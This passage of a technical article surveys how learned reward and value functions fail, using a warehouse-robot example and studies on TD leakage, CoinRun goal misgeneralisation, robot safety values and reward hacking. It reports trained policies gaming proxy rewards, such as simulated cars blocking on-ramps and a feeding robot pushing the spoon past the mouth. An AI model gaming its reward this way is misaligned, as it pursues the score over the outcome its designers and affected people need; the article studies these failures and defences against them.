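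The bound also describes only the end of training, which may be a long way off. Bhandari and colleagues analyse a version of TD(0) that applies the average update at each step. They show that the squared distance to the final weights shrinks at least as fast as

e^(−(1 − γ)² ω T / 4)

where T is the number of updates and ω measures how much the data vary along the combination of features that varies least. The previous section calculated a figure of 0.0025 for the combination that distinguishes the person detector from the walkway sensor. Their theorem requires smaller feature values, which reduces it to 0.00025. At a discount rate of 0.9, it then takes about 1.1 million updates before the theorem guarantees that the squared distance has halved, and at 0.99 it takes a hundred times as many. Real training may be much faster than this worst case. Still, the formula shows that a long planning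 horizon can weaken the guarantee for exactly the distinction that matters here.

### Leakage across a sharp boundary

In *Temporal Difference Learning with Neural Networks*, Penedones, Vincent and colleagues (2018) tested what happens when a wall separates places with nearly the same features. Their agent wandered at random through small two-dimensional mazes, and the network's only inputs were the agent's coordinates. Two points on either side of a thin wall therefore had almost the same inputs, although their true values could be very different. The researchers trained networks on 100 runs and compared the networks' estimates with accurate values obtained by simulating 1,000 runs from each point of a grid.

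One maze had two separate rooms, with a reward only in the lower one, so the true value of the upper room was zero everywhere. Monte Carlo learning made errors almost only near the wall. Temporal-difference learning overestimated the upper room well beyond the wall and seemed to underestimate the lower room. In an S-shaped maze, high values leaked through the walls on both sides into a middle corridor whose true value was almost zero.

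To show why this happens, Penedones and colleagues analyse a line of states numbered 0, 1, 2 and so on. All the true values are zero, but the function is forced to give state 0 a wrong value. The agent steps away from state 0 with probability p and back towards it with probability q = 1 − p, where p is less than one half. After temporal-difference learning, the error shrinks with each step away from state 0 by the factor

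[1 − √(1 − 4pqγ²)] / (2pγ)

For p = 0.4 and a discount rate of 0.9, this factor is about 0.73, so an error of 9.99 at state 0 is still 2.1 five steps away. With a discount rate of 0.99, the factor is 0.96 and the error five steps away is 8.0. A Monte Carlo learner would have no error in any state except the first, because all the returns it observed would be zero.

They also connect the leak to a result by Ollivier. For policies that make each move as often as its reverse, such as a random walk, TD(0) minimises

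γ × (mismatch between the errors of successive states) + (1 − γ) × (average squared error)

At a discount rate of 0.99, the first term, which measures how much the error differs between successive states, has 99 times the weight of the second, which measures the size of the error. An error that is the same throughout a region therefore adds very little to the total, while a sudden jump from a wrong value to a right one adds a lot, so temporal-difference learning spreads the error out.

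These old experiments used toy mazes, so they don't show how often the problem occurs in large systems. The mechanism is still relevant to anyone auditing a critic that takes positions or images as input. A safety fence in a warehouse is one such boundary, because the robot can safely pass close to a person on the far side and the coordinates on the two sides are almost equal. Penedones and colleagues also show that the general error bound holds in their example but can't be used to predict whether leakage will occur, so an auditor has to look for it near the boundaries.

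### The critic and the policy can learn different things

All of this concerns the critic's scores. The policy may not follow those scores, even though it learned from them, as the CoinRun experiments by Langosco and colleagues show.

In CoinRun, the agent starts on the left of an automatically generated level and has to get past enemies and obstacles to reach a coin worth 10 points. During training, the coin was always at the right end of the level, next to a wall, and touching the coin ended the episode. When the researchers moved the coin to random places, the agent generally ignored it and ran to the end of the level. Varying the coin's position in training made this less common. The researchers then examined the critic separately.

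First they compared the critic's average output for 950 images from different stages of the levels, with and without a visible coin. The value was much higher at the end of a level than elsewhere. The coin made no significant difference at any stage, including the end, where the agent had always earned its reward in training. To find out which parts of the picture raised the value there, they calculated how sensitive the output was to each pixel. The output was at least as sensitive to the end wall as to the coin, so the critic had apparently learned to value the wall.

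The researchers tested whether the policy had the same goal as the critic by letting the agent walk through the wall. The critic gave its highest value to the near side, where the agent is just touching the wall, so a policy that followed the critic would have stopped there or come back after passing through. The agent reached the wall in 114 cases and kept going right in all of them. The policy had learned to move right as a proxy for reaching the coin, whereas the critic's proxy was the wall.

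The two proxies could coexist because no training episode distinguished them. Moving right always led to the wall, and the episode ended at the coin beside it. The critic's scores influenced the policy only through weight updates during training. After training, an agent of this kind chooses its moves with the policy network alone.

The pixel measurements are the weakest part of this evidence, since they measure sensitivity to small changes in a pixel, which isn't the same as the effect of removing a whole object. The result with the permeable wall doesn't depend on them. The evidence also comes from only one game, so it doesn't show how often critics and policies diverge elsewhere. But one clear case refutes the assumption that auditing the critic also audits the policy. Langosco and colleagues note that a policy could pursue the wrong goal even if its critic had learned the true value function.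 An auditor of an agent like this also has to test the policy's behaviour in states where the suspected proxies lead to different actions.

### Safety value functions in robotics

Some robots use a value function while running. A safety value function estimates whether the robot will ever break a safety constraint, and engineers can use this estimate to decide when a recovery controller should take over. If the estimate is wrong, the recovery controller may never start.

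*Safe Value Functions* (Massiani, Heim and colleagues, 2021) considers systems with a set of failure states. It proves that, under its conditions, some finite penalty for failure is large enough to make every optimal controller avoid failure wherever that is possible, and that any larger penalty also works. But the theorem applies to exact value functions, and the paper explicitly leaves approximation errors aside. In the warehouse, raising the penalty from 10 to 1,000 would change the regression's prediction off the walkways from −0.01 to −1, which would be 999 too high for each of the eight people there. No penalty will keep the robot away from those people if the function cannot distinguish them from empty floor.

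Recent measurements show how large the errors of learned safety values can be. Chen, Li and colleagues (2026), in *λ-Reachability*, trained them for a Unitree G1 humanoid robot. The robot had to keep its balance on flat or rough ground, or keep its balance while avoiding moving obstacles. A safety signal is positive when the robot is violating a constraint at that moment, and the safety value is the worst signal from now on:

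safety value now = the larger of (signal now, safety value at the next step)

This is a temporal-difference rule with a maximum in place of a sum. The standard method uses the estimate one step ahead as part of its target. The newer method takes the worst signal over a random number of steps and uses an estimate only at the end of that stretch, if at all. The random number averages 100, but the stretch stops early if the run ends first. The researchers also trained a third function on labels from the complete runs, which are rarely available in practice. The table gives, for each function, the share of states that it scored as safe but that led to a violation.

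| Task | One-step targets | Multi-step targets | Labels from complete runs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Simulation, flat ground | 49.3% | 0.2% | 0.1% |
| Simulation, rough ground | 59.7% | 6.5% | 2.7% |
| Simulation, moving obstacles | 60.5% | 6.1% | 2.1% |
| Real robot, flat ground | 45.2% | 20.3% | 19.9% |
| Real robot, moving obstacles | 72.2% | 30.5% | 23.2% |

The one-step function classified about half or more of the dangerous states as safe. The paper attributes this to the way each update carries information about a fall back by only one step, along with errors in the estimates. The failure is therefore partly due to how slowly the information spreads, and longer training might have reduced it. The experiments don't test for proxy features, so they cannot show how much of the error came from the inputs.

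In the obstacle task, average error was a poor guide to how many dangerous states each function missed. In simulation, the one-step function missed 60.5% of them and the multi-step function missed 6.1%, but their mean squared errors differed only modestly, at 0.18 and 0.13. The function trained on complete runs missed only a third as many dangerous states as the multi-step function, but its error was slightly higher, at 0.14, so choosing between the two by average error would have meant picking the more dangerous one.

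The better methods did worse on the real robot than in simulation, probably because the robot's sensors are noisy and its movements are harder to predict. On flat ground, targets with an average look-ahead of two steps missed slightly fewer dangerous states than the 100-step version (18.8% compared with 20.3%), so the best look-ahead in simulation may not be the best on the robot. The labels are also imperfect, because the researchers had to assume that a robot that was safe at the end of a run would stay safe.

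*Offline Policy Evaluation for Manipulation Policies via Discounted Liveness Formulation* (2026) comes closer to the problem of shared features. Wang, Bowden and colleagues trained value functions to estimate how close a robot arm was to finishing its task, using labels that recorded only whether each run had succeeded or run out of time. Their method corrects for runs that stopped too early by giving more optimistic values to states in timed-out runs that resemble states from successful ones. This made the functions much better at recognising states from which the arm would succeed. It also made them consistently somewhat worse than the alternatives at recognising failing runs, because some states that led to failure looked enough like successful ones to receive more optimistic values too.

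The effect was clearest when the arm had to place a square nut on a peg. Successful and failing runs often looked identical until something went wrong, and the arm could not recover from dropping the nut. In one run, the function scored a misaligned grasp poorly a few steps before the nut slipped. But the nut sometimes slipped from a grasp that looked good even to the researchers, and then the value changed only as the slip happened. In another run, an off-centre grasp received a bad score, but it shifted into a proper one when it touched the peg, and the run succeeded. The grasp's appearance was a proxy for how securely it held the nut. This proxy was informative most of the time, but it could make the value too high before a slip or too low before a success.

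Wang and colleagues tried three image encoders (networks that turn a camera picture into features) on the cloth-folding task and found little difference between them. If none of the pictures shows how firmly the gripper holds an object, a better encoder probably won't help, but a sensor that measures the grip might.

### Language models trained without a critic

The backward spread of value errors matters less for many current language models because their training has no critic. The older standard method, proximal policy optimisation (PPO), does train a critic, and the CoinRun agent learned the same way. Group relative policy optimisation (GRPO) instead compares several answers that the model writes to the same prompt. A reward model or an automatic checker scores the answers, and training uses each score relative to the group's average. With scores of 1.7, 0.2, 0.9 and 1.2, the average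 is 1.0, so training makes the first and last answers more likely and the other two less likely. REINFORCE leave-one-out (RLOO) compares each answer with the average of the others. Direct preference optimisation (DPO) trains the language model on pairs of preferred and rejected answers, without a critic or a separate reward model.

With these methods, errors in an estimate of future reward can't spread to earlier tokens, but errors in a reward model still affect the policy. GRPO subtracts the average reward of a group of answers, which cancels any error that adds the same amount to every answer. But if an error adds 0.5 only to the longest answer, training makes long answers more likely.

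## What happens when a policy is optimised against the proxy

A held-out test measures a reward model's error on states that occur about as often as they did in the training data. Optimising a policy against the model makes high-scoring states more frequent, including states that the model overrates. The test may have sampled those overrated states only a few times or never, so a good test result is weak evidence that the model is accurate on the states the policy reaches.

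### Two policies with the same learned score

Suppose we train two robots on the warehouse reward model, which gives −9.9 on the walkways and −0.01 everywhere else. Both learn to avoid the walkways and spend 1% of their time there. One learns an open-floor policy, which mostly crosses empty floor and spends 5% of its time off the walkways with a person within a metre. The other learns a packing-area policy, which takes a shortcut past staff who are packing boxes and spends 25% of its time off the walkways and that close to a person.

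These shares are called occupancies. A policy's occupancy of a state is the share of time it spends there, with later steps discounted. The policy's score is its average reward over all states, weighted by occupancy.

| | Logged policy | Open-floor policy | Packing-area policy |
|---|---|---|---|
| On a walkway, person near | 19.8% | 0.99% | 0.99% |
| On a walkway, nobody near | 0.2% | 0.01% | 0.01% |
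| Off the walkways, person near | 0.08% | 5% | 25% |
| Off the walkways, nobody near | 79.92% | 94% | 74% |
| Learned score | −1.99 | −0.109 | −0.109 |
| True score | −1.99 | −0.60 | −2.60 |

Both new policies get the same learned score, 0.01 × −9.9 + 0.99 × −0.01 = −0.109, because that score depends only on the time spent on walkways. The true score is −10 times the share of time spent near a person. By that measure, the open-floor policy is much better than the policy that produced the log, and the packing-area policy is worse.

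The model's root-mean-square error is 0.53 on the log and 5.0 on the states that the packing-area policy visits. The model has not changed, but people off the walkways are about 310 times as common in those states as on the log.

### Three robots trained on accurate reward functions

Tien and colleagues found the same pattern in simulation. They trained policies for three tasks, using reward functions that had agreed with 93 to 98% of test comparisons. A two-jointed arm had to reach a target, a robot had to feed a patient with a spoon, and another had to scratch an itch on a patient's arm.

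The researchers generated the training data by replacing varying shares of an expert policy's actions with random ones. They recorded 324 runs and compared all 52,326 pairs. They used the true reward to label the better run in each pair, so the labels contained no mistakes. They then trained one set of policies on the learned reward and another on the true reward, with a million steps for each policy.

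| Task | Test accuracy | Success rate, learned reward | Success rate, true reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reaching | 96.6% | 0.10 | 0.83 |
| Feeding | 97.6% | 0.60 | 0.99 |
| Scratching | 92.8% | 0.01 | 0.97 |

Poor policy training could also produce low success rates, so the researchers scored both sets of policies with the learned reward. In the feeding task, the policies trained on the learned reward averaged 277 and those trained on the true reward averaged 124. The learned reward also gave higher scores to the worse policies in the other two tasks. Training had therefore optimised the learned reward successfully, and the low success rates were due to errors in that reward.

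The feeding robot moved the spoon towards the patient's mouth and then on behind the head. The true reward depends on the distance between spoon and mouth, but the learned function used the signed difference between their positions. If this difference is +10 when the spoon is 10 cm in front of the mouth, it is 0 at the mouth and −10 when the spoon is 10 cm behind it. In most training runs the spoon approached from the front, where a lower value does mean a shorter distance. A function that rewards low values ranks positions in front of the mouth correctly, but it rates a spoon behind the head above one in the mouth.

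The reaching arm folded up and spun. States with fast joints had slightly higher rewards in the training data, and the function had learned a small positive weight for speed. This weight made little difference at ordinary speeds, but the policy could spin the arm much faster than anything in the data. The function had correctly ranked a run with a folded arm below a successful one, but it still gave a high score to a folded arm that was spinning.

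More comparisons did not reliably help. In the reaching task, increasing the number of comparisons from 780 to 52,326 raised test accuracy from 93.9% to 96.6%, but the true reward of the resulting policies fell from −13.3 to −42.7. In the feeding task, more comparisons raised the success rate from 0.06 to 0.60. These failures are not inevitable, because in a simulated running robot task, where the true reward depends almost entirely on forward speed, the function learned from the largest dataset correctly scored the expert policy above the policy trained on that function.

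### Distractors, noise and hidden causes

Tien and colleagues varied the conditions one at a time to see what made the problem worse. They started with distractors, inputs that have no effect on the true reward. In the reaching task, these included the joint angles and speeds, and performance improved almost in proportion to the number of distractors removed. Removing distractors did not help in the feeding task, because the learned reward function relied wrongly on the position of the spoon relative to the mouth, which does affect the true reward. Deleting irrelevant features doesn't prevent errors in how the function uses a relevant one.

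Noisy labels also led to far worse policies than perfect labels did, although test accuracy was at least as high. The researchers simulated a person who chooses between runs with the probabilities of the Bradley–Terry model and so sometimes picks the worse one. This mislabelled fewer than 3% of the pairs.

The researchers compared the learned and true rewards directly using EPIC, a distance that is 0 for equivalent reward functions. The result depended on which states they used. On the training states, the feeding reward learned from noisy labels was closer to the true reward than the one learned from perfect labels (0.136 compared with 0.165). On the states that the policies visited, it was further away (0.164 compared with 0.130). The reward learned by a larger network was also closer to the true reward on the training states but further away on the states that the policy visited.

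The hidden-cause experiment removed information about the food from the feeding robot's inputs. With the full inputs, and apparently a larger reward network than in the main experiment, the robot succeeded in 97% of runs. Without the food information it succeeded in 4%, because it brought the spoon to the mouth but spilled the food. A policy trained on the true reward with the same restricted inputs succeeded in 99%. The robot could therefore feed the patient without information about the food, but the reward model needed that information to learn what counted as success.

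In this case the fault was visible on ordinary data. The EPIC distance on the training states was 0.68, compared with 0.17 for the model with full inputs. An engineer could not have calculated either figure without the true reward.

The scratching reward depends on a combination of contact, movement and force. The model failed to learn it even with all the necessary readings, more data and a larger network. Performance rose sharply when the researchers added one feature that recorded whether the robot had just scratched the itch.

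### When low test error cannot guarantee a good policy

These experiments show that an accurate reward model can produce a bad policy, but not how general the problem is. *The Perils of Optimizing Learned Reward Functions*, by Lukas, summarises a mathematical analysis of this question. The analysis measures a policy by its regret, which is the shortfall from the best possible return divided by the gap between the best and worst possible returns. If the best and worst warehouse policies scored 0 and −10, the packing-area policy would have a regret of 0.26.

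Error-regret mismatch occurs when a reward model has low average error on the training distribution but the best policy under that model has high regret. Given a maximum average error and a maximum regret, a training distribution counts as safe only if every reward model within the error limit leads to a policy within the regret limit. A single reward model that fails this condition makes the distribution unsafe, even if training would almost never produce that model.

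If the training distribution gives every state and action some probability, a small enough average error guarantees low regret. However, the largest average error that still gives this guarantee shrinks with the probability of the rarest case, because a failure in a rare state barely changes the average. In a large environment, that error is usually too small to reach in practice.

The negative result assumes a fixed limit on the reward model's average error. Suppose some bad policy stays within a region that makes up 0.1% of the training data. A reward model could be exactly right everywhere else and overrate this region by the full range of the rewards. Its average error would be only 0.1% of that range, but the bad policy would be optimal under this model. A limit of 1% allows such a model, so the training distribution is unsafe at that limit.

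Collecting different data may only move the problem. If there are 200 bad policies, each confined to a separate region, then at least one region gets no more than 0.5% of the data, however the engineers distribute it. A reward model could be wrong throughout that region and still meet an error limit of 1%, so no training distribution is safe. Lukas argues that chatbots come close to this because a harmful answer can take so many forms. For example, a reward model may have almost no training data on harmful answers in which a cat emoji replaces every space, and could score them highly with almost no effect on its test error.

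The usual training method for chatbots penalises departures from the original model, but according to the analysis, this penalty does not restore the guarantee. The distribution is still unsafe if every prompt has at least one bad answer that the original model is sufficiently unlikely to give.

These are all worst-case results. The analysis treats training as a black box and does not estimate how often real training produces the harmful reward models. Lukas acknowledges that deep learning usually does better than worst-case theory predicts, and describes the results as weak evidence that current methods are not ready for high-stakes use. Ordinary training did produce such failures in Tien and colleagues' robots, though only in three simulated tasks.

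### A bound for correlated proxies

A guarantee is possible if it accounts for how far the new policy has moved from the old one. *Correlated Proxies* (Laidlaw, Singhal and Dragan, 2024) starts with a reference policy, such as typical human driving or a language model before reward training. It calls a learned reward an r-correlated proxy if it has a positive correlation r with the true reward over the states and actions of the reference policy. The two rewards can differ by any amount in states that the reference policy seldom visits.

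Reward hacking then means that a policy optimised for the proxy gets a lower true reward than the reference policy. This threshold is reasonable because below it the designers would have done better to keep the reference policy. The definition also excludes reward functions that were never plausible. Optimising the negative of the true reward would be disastrous, but it isn't reward hacking because its correlation with the true reward is −1.

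In the warehouse, the reference policy is the logged policy, and r is 0.991. The packing-area policy's true score is −2.60, below the logged policy's −1.99, so it is reward hacking, whereas the open-floor policy is not.

Liu, Sun and Zheng (2026), in *Robust Optimization for Mitigating Reward Hacking with Correlated Proxies*, prove a lower bound on the true improvement:

improvement ≥ r × a − √(1 − r²) × √(χ² − a²)

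The improvement is the new policy's true score minus the reference policy's, in standard deviations of the true reward. The letter a stands for the same difference in the learned score, in standard deviations of the learned reward. Both standard deviations are over the states of the reference policy. The remaining term, χ² (chi-squared), measures how far the occupancies have changed:

χ² = Σ (new occupancy)² / (reference occupancy) − 1

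If nothing has changed, χ² is 0. It grows quickly when the new policy spends time in states that were rare before.

The bound comes from treating the standardised true and learned rewards as vectors of length 1 and the change in occupancies as a vector of length √χ². The true reward has a component r along the learned reward and a perpendicular remainder of length √(1 − r²). The change in occupancies has a component a along the learned reward and a perpendicular remainder of length √(χ² − a²). The components along the learned reward contribute r × a to the improvement in true reward. The remainders reduce it most when they point in opposite directions, so the bound subtracts the product of their lengths.

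For both warehouse policies, a is (−0.109 + 1.988) / 3.96, or 0.475, but χ² differs. The time spent near people off the walkways adds 0.05² / 0.0008, or about 3.1, to χ² for the open-floor policy and 0.25² / 0.0008, or about 78, for the packing-area policy.

| | Open-floor policy | Packing-area policy |
|---|---|---|
| r × a | 0.47 | 0.47 |
| χ² | 3.23 | 77.8 |
| Amount subtracted | 0.23 | 1.16 |
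| Lower bound on improvement | +0.24 | −0.69 |
| Actual improvement | +0.35 | −0.15 |

The bound proves that the open-floor policy is better than the logged one. It can't prove this for the packing-area policy, which is in fact worse. However, a policy with a negative bound can still be better than the logged one. If walkway time stays at 1%, the bound turns negative when the robot spends about 10% of its time near people off the walkways, but the true score doesn't fall below the logged policy's until about 19%.

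Laidlaw and colleagues had already proved a similar bound, [a − √((1 − r²)χ²)] / r. For the open-floor policy, their bound gives 0.240 and the newer one gives 0.242. The newer bound is never lower than theirs.

### Why limited optimisation often helps

Engineers often get good results by optimising imperfect proxies. The warehouse model is right about most states, so at first a higher learned score means a higher true score. Suppose the robot with the packing-area policy first reduced its walkway time from 20% to 5% by taking only routes across empty floor. If it met people on those routes as rarely as in the log, its learned and true scores would both rise from −1.99 to −0.50. To get from 5% to 1%, it had to cut through the packing area. That raised the learned score to −0.109 but lowered the true score to −2.60, so stopping training at 5% would have produced a much better robot.

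*Goodhart's Law in Reinforcement Learning* explains this rise and fall geometrically. The possible combinations of occupancies form a shape with flat sides, and optimisation moves the policy through it in the direction that raises the proxy fastest. If the directions of the true and proxy rewards are less than 90 degrees apart, both rewards increase until the policy reaches a side. After that, the policy can only move along the side, which may still raise the proxy while lowering the true reward. This risk grows as the policy reaches more sides. In the warehouse, the policy reaches a side when it has used up the routes over empty floor.

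The paper uses this to derive an early-stopping rule. Given an upper limit on the angle between the proxy and true rewards, training stops as soon as any reward within that angle of the proxy could start to fall. The rule provably avoids the decline in true reward, but it can sacrifice a lot of reward and requires knowing the limit.

A commenter on the post objects that the real problem is generalisation. If a proxy is within ε of the true value everywhere, optimising it can lose at most 2ε of true value, since the proxy can overrate the chosen option by ε and underrate the best one by ε. Serious failures happen because the proxy is accurate in familiar conditions and badly wrong elsewhere. The warehouse model fits this description. Its largest error is 9.99, so the bound on the loss is about 20 points, which is more than the whole penalty. A co-author of the paper replied that the angle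 compares rewards across all states and actions equally, so two rewards can be close on the states a particular policy visits and still be far apart by this measure. That makes the angle a stricter test than a held-out test on logged data, but also much harder to estimate.

### Penalties for leaving the reference policy

Early stopping limits how far a policy moves. A penalty can instead discourage it from moving in risky directions. Laidlaw and colleagues derive this objective from their bound:

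learned score − λ × √χ²

In the theory, λ is the standard deviation of the learned reward times √(1 − r²), so the penalty is larger when the correlation is weaker. In the warehouse, λ is 0.52. The penalised scores rank the policies correctly, with −1.05 for the open-floor policy, −1.99 for the logged policy and −4.72 for the packing-area policy.

Chatbot training usually uses a different penalty, the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence between the new and original models' choices of response. One difference from the χ² penalty is that KL divergence grows only with the logarithm of the ratio between new and old frequencies. If people off the walkways were ten times rarer in the warehouse log, √χ² for the open-floor policy would rise from 1.8 to 5.6, but the KL divergence between the occupancies only from 0.33 to 0.44.

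The usual penalty also compares only the actions a policy chooses in each state. It doesn't account for how often the policy reaches those states, so small differences in actions can add up. Suppose the logged robot has a 0.1% chance at each step of turning into an aisle that it cannot leave, and the new robot has a 1% chance. Their actions are nearly identical at each step, but after 100 steps the logged robot has about a 10% chance of being in the aisle and the new one about 63%. Laidlaw and colleagues show the same problem in an insulin controller that gave slightly less insulin than the reference policy at each step, and the simulated patient's glucose ended up far outside the healthy range. They also prove that almost no penalty on actions alone can guarantee a lower bound on the true improvement.

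For a chatbot that gives one response to each prompt, the two kinds of penalty are equivalent. Laidlaw and colleagues expected them to differ once language-model agents were trained on long conversations or with tools.

Occupancies are difficult to calculate in large environments. The researchers therefore trained a second network, called a discriminator, to distinguish the new policy's states and actions from those of the reference policy, and used its output to estimate the ratio of the occupancies. They named the method occupancy-regularised policy optimisation (ORPO) and tested it in five environments where optimising the proxy without a penalty led to reward hacking. In the traffic simulator, for instance, the proxy was average speed, and the self-driving cars learned to block the on-ramps so that traffic on the motorway moved faster. The table gives the median true reward for each type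 of penalty at its best strength.

| Environment | Reference policy | No penalty | KL penalty on actions | χ² penalty on occupancy | Trained on true reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Traffic (thousands) | −2.28 | −57.38 | −1.33 | −1.15 | −0.93 |
| Pandemic control | −12.26 | −29.57 | −12.20 | −11.17 | −2.65 |
| Glucose control (thousands) | −72.6 | −599.0 | −73.4 | −47.6 | −43.4 |
| Chatbot | 16.37 | 9.16 | 16.81 | 16.94 | not tested |
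| Tomato-watering grid | 5.86 | 2.35 | 6.33 | 9.17 | 8.54 |

With the occupancy penalty, the policies beat the reference policy in all five environments. The KL penalty on actions prevented the worst outcomes but brought almost no improvement in the pandemic and glucose environments. Both penalties would probably do less well in practice, because the researchers chose the penalty strengths using the true reward, which an engineer wouldn't have. The chatbot's "true" reward was itself a larger reward model.

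Penalties can also fail. When Tien and colleagues added a KL penalty, also estimated with a discriminator, their policies did even worse. They suggest that the discriminator gave the policy another imperfect function to exploit.

### Training against the worst plausible reward

Liu and colleagues treat the true reward as unknown. They consider every reward function that has the required correlation with the proxy, find the one under which the current policy does worst, and train the policy to do as well as possible under it. The worst-case reward has an exact formula, so this max-min training doesn't need a second network to search for it. For each policy, the worst-case score relative to the reference policy is the lower bound from the previous calculation. Inverse reward design, a related method, instead infers the intended reward from the proxy and the environment in which the designers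 chose it.

The researchers compared the method with ORPO in versions of the same five environments. The reference policies in these versions have different scores, so the figures are not directly comparable with those in the previous table.

| Environment | True reward: reference | True reward: ORPO | True reward: max-min | Worst case: ORPO | Worst case: max-min |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Traffic | −1,004 | −666 | −750 | −19,600 | −268 |
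| Pandemic control | −12.01 | −12.84 | −11.01 | −5.3 million | −63 |
| Glucose control (true rewards in thousands) | −79.7 | −49.7 | −48.2 | −27.5 | −1.7 |
| Chatbot | 15.97 | 16.51 | 16.32 | −1.84 | −0.10 |
| Tomato-watering grid | 5.96 | 9.10 | 8.24 | −1.51 | −1.37 |

Compared with ORPO, max-min training gives up some true reward for more protection against bad outcomes. It improved the worst case and beat the reference policy's true reward in all five environments. ORPO had a higher true reward than max-min training in three of them, but fell below the reference policy in the pandemic environment.

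The worst-case figures are in standard deviations of the true reward, and all of them are negative. The max-min policies were better than the reference policy, but the bound did not prove this in any of these environments. The warehouse bound could prove an improvement because the correlation there is 0.991, whereas the researchers used correlations between 0.3 and 0.9 for these environments.

A narrower set of possible rewards gives stronger guarantees. In a second version of the method, Liu and colleagues assumed that the true reward was a weighted sum of known features, and the worst case became positive, at +0.20 for traffic and +0.65 for the pandemic. But these guarantees depended on the feature list being complete. Liu and colleagues had used only the proxy's features, and the true pandemic reward also includes political cost. When they recalculated with the true reward's features,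 the worst cases fell to −0.12 for traffic and −0.17 for the pandemic.

The method also requires someone to choose a value for the correlation. In the tomato-watering grid, training with a value between 0.2 and 0.6 gave true rewards from 6.7 to 8.2, above the reference policy's 5.96. With 0.7, the true reward fell to 0.16. Liu and colleagues chose the value with the best worst-case score, which can be calculated without the true reward. They recommend starting with a moderate value if nothing better is available.

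### What these methods cannot cover

Both bounds require the new policy to stay within the states and actions that the reference policy visits. If the reference policy never visits a state, any time the new policy spends there makes χ² infinite. The correlation doesn't limit the true reward of such a state, so the worst case can be arbitrarily bad. Liu and colleagues had to exclude runs that entered such states from their worst-case figures and report the time spent there separately.

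In theory, an infinite χ² penalty would keep the policy out of states that the reference policy never visits, but a discriminator only estimates χ². Liu and colleagues found that the original ORPO policies still entered such states because their discriminators had had too little training. More training roughly halved the time spent in these states in the traffic environment. In the pandemic and glucose environments, the discriminator detected no such states, but the researchers warn that it may have missed rare events.

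Staying close to an unsafe reference policy is also unsafe. The bounds measure improvement over that policy, and a policy can be better than a harmful one and still do harm. The warehouse's logged policy spends a fifth of its time within a metre of somebody. The open-floor policy reduces this to 6%, so it passes the test, but it meets people off the walkways more than 60 times as often as the logged policy does. If those people are less prepared for a robot than staff on the walkways, the true penalty of 10 is too low for them and the apparent improvement may not be real. The engineers would have to examine the true reward itself to discover this, since neither penalties nor max-min training can correct it.

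The calculation also fails if the discriminator cannot detect the safety property. If it receives only the walkway sensor's reading, both new policies appear to have cut their time on walkways from 20% to 1%, and χ² is 0.226 for both. This equals a², so the bound subtracts nothing and guarantees an improvement of 0.47 for each policy. The actual changes are +0.35 and −0.15, so the guarantee is false in both cases. The proofs assume that the true reward depends only on the states as the discriminator records them, and this assumption fails here because the record omits people.

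## Checking whether the feature set can express each safety property

Before anyone trains a policy, an auditor can compare a reward or value function's features with a separate list of facts that should change its score, to check whether the features omit something as important as the presence of people.

### Listing the safety properties

The list of safety properties should come from hazard analysis, a systematic study of how a system could cause harm, and from records of accidents and near misses. For the warehouse, it might include "person within a metre", "unstable load" and "blocked fire door". An auditor who starts from the feature list instead may confirm that the function registers walkways without checking whether it registers people.

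Past errors alone are not a good enough guide to which features a reward function needs. *Active Inverse Reward Design* (Mindermann, Shah and colleagues, 2018) describes Alice, who designs a reward function for a program that buys flights. She would pay $5 to avoid a stopover and $3 to avoid an overnight flight. Her first version counts only the price, and the program picks a $6 flight with a stopover. She adds a penalty for stopovers, the program picks the $7 nonstop flight she wanted, and she thinks she has finished. Because the program never wrongly chose an overnight flight in training, she has forgotten to penalize them, and it later buys one.

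Each entry also needs a definition that two people would apply the same way. For "person within a metre", they have to know which part of the robot to measure from and whether somebody behind a safety fence counts.

### Labelling the states and counting disagreements

The auditor next labels a sample of states for each property, using a source that is not an input to the function. In the warehouse, people could label footage from ceiling cameras without seeing the function's features or scores. Labels from the walkway sensor would be useless because they would always match the walkway feature.

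Small labelling errors matter a great deal when the property is rare. Suppose the labellers wrongly report a person in one empty state in a thousand. Off the walkways, that gives 8 false reports alongside the 8 real people, so half of the apparent dangerous cases would be mistakes. Checking every discordant case a second time removes most of these, but it doesn't recover people the labellers missed, because those states are among the thousands labelled as empty floor. The auditor can estimate how often labellers miss people by mixing in staged footage of people and counting how many go unreported.

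Once the cases are labeled, the auditor cross-tabulates each property with each feature and counts the disagreements in each direction. For the walkway feature, the warehouse table gives 20 empty walkways and 8 people off the walkways. These counts should be kept separate because the overall agreement of 99.72% does not show how many of the disagreements are dangerous. A feature with many possible values, such as a distance reading, must first be divided into bands.

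### Three possible findings

The features cannot fully express a property if two states have identical readings but different labels. With only the walkway sensor, a state with a person off the walkways has the same reading as 7,992 empty states. The features determine the property h only if P(h = 1 | x) is 0 or 1 for every combination of readings x that occurs.

| Warehouse inputs and data | Finding | What follows |
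|---|---|---|
| Walkway sensor only | The features cannot express the property | Add a sensor or feature, because more training on the same inputs cannot help |
| Walkway sensor and person detector, no discordant cases | The features can express the property, but it always agrees with the proxy | Collect discordant cases, because more data of the same kind cannot help |
| Walkway sensor and person detector, 28 discordant cases | The features can express the property, and the data separate it from the proxy | Test whether the trained function uses the detector |

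Even when the data separate the two, the model may learn the distinction so slowly that it still relies mostly on the walkway when training stops.

Human demonstrations bring a further ambiguity, because they may not show whether a property matters at all. Merker, Walker and Bobu (2026), in *Robots That Know What to Ask*, imagine somebody guiding a robot arm that carries a cup of coffee. The person concentrates on keeping the cup upright and passes a laptop at varying distances. The robot can't tell whether the person doesn't care about the laptop or was just too busy to keep a steady distance from it. In their model,

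probability of a demonstration ∝ exp(Σ attention to feature × weight of feature × value of feature)

If the attention to a feature is zero, every possible weight predicts the same demonstrations.

The method flags a feature when its value varies widely between demonstrations. It decides what counts as wide by comparing the variance with that of simulated policies that either optimise the feature or ignore it. The robot then names the feature and asks for new demonstrations. In a study with 12 people and a real arm, demonstrations given after such an explanation raised a normalised reward score by 0.021 on average, while demonstrations without guidance lowered it by 0.018. The explanation always named the right feature, so the study did not test whether the method can find that feature, only whether asking for new demonstrations helps. The variance test could miss some safety properties, because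 a feature that hardly varies in the training area may look like one that the demonstrator controlled carefully.

A follow-up paper, *Asking Smarter Questions* (Merker, Walker and Bobu, 2026), replaces the new demonstrations with choices between two runs. The robot keeps what it has learned about well-taught features, discards what it has learned about flagged ones, and picks questions that reduce the remaining uncertainty. In simulation, this beat the standard method by an average of 13.0% after five questions across 20 configurations. When the diagnosis wrongly flagged a well-taught feature, the robot discarded useful information and did worse until the answers made up for it. Both methods take the list of candidate features as given, so they can help separate a property from its proxy but can't help find a missing feature.

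### Probes and what they show

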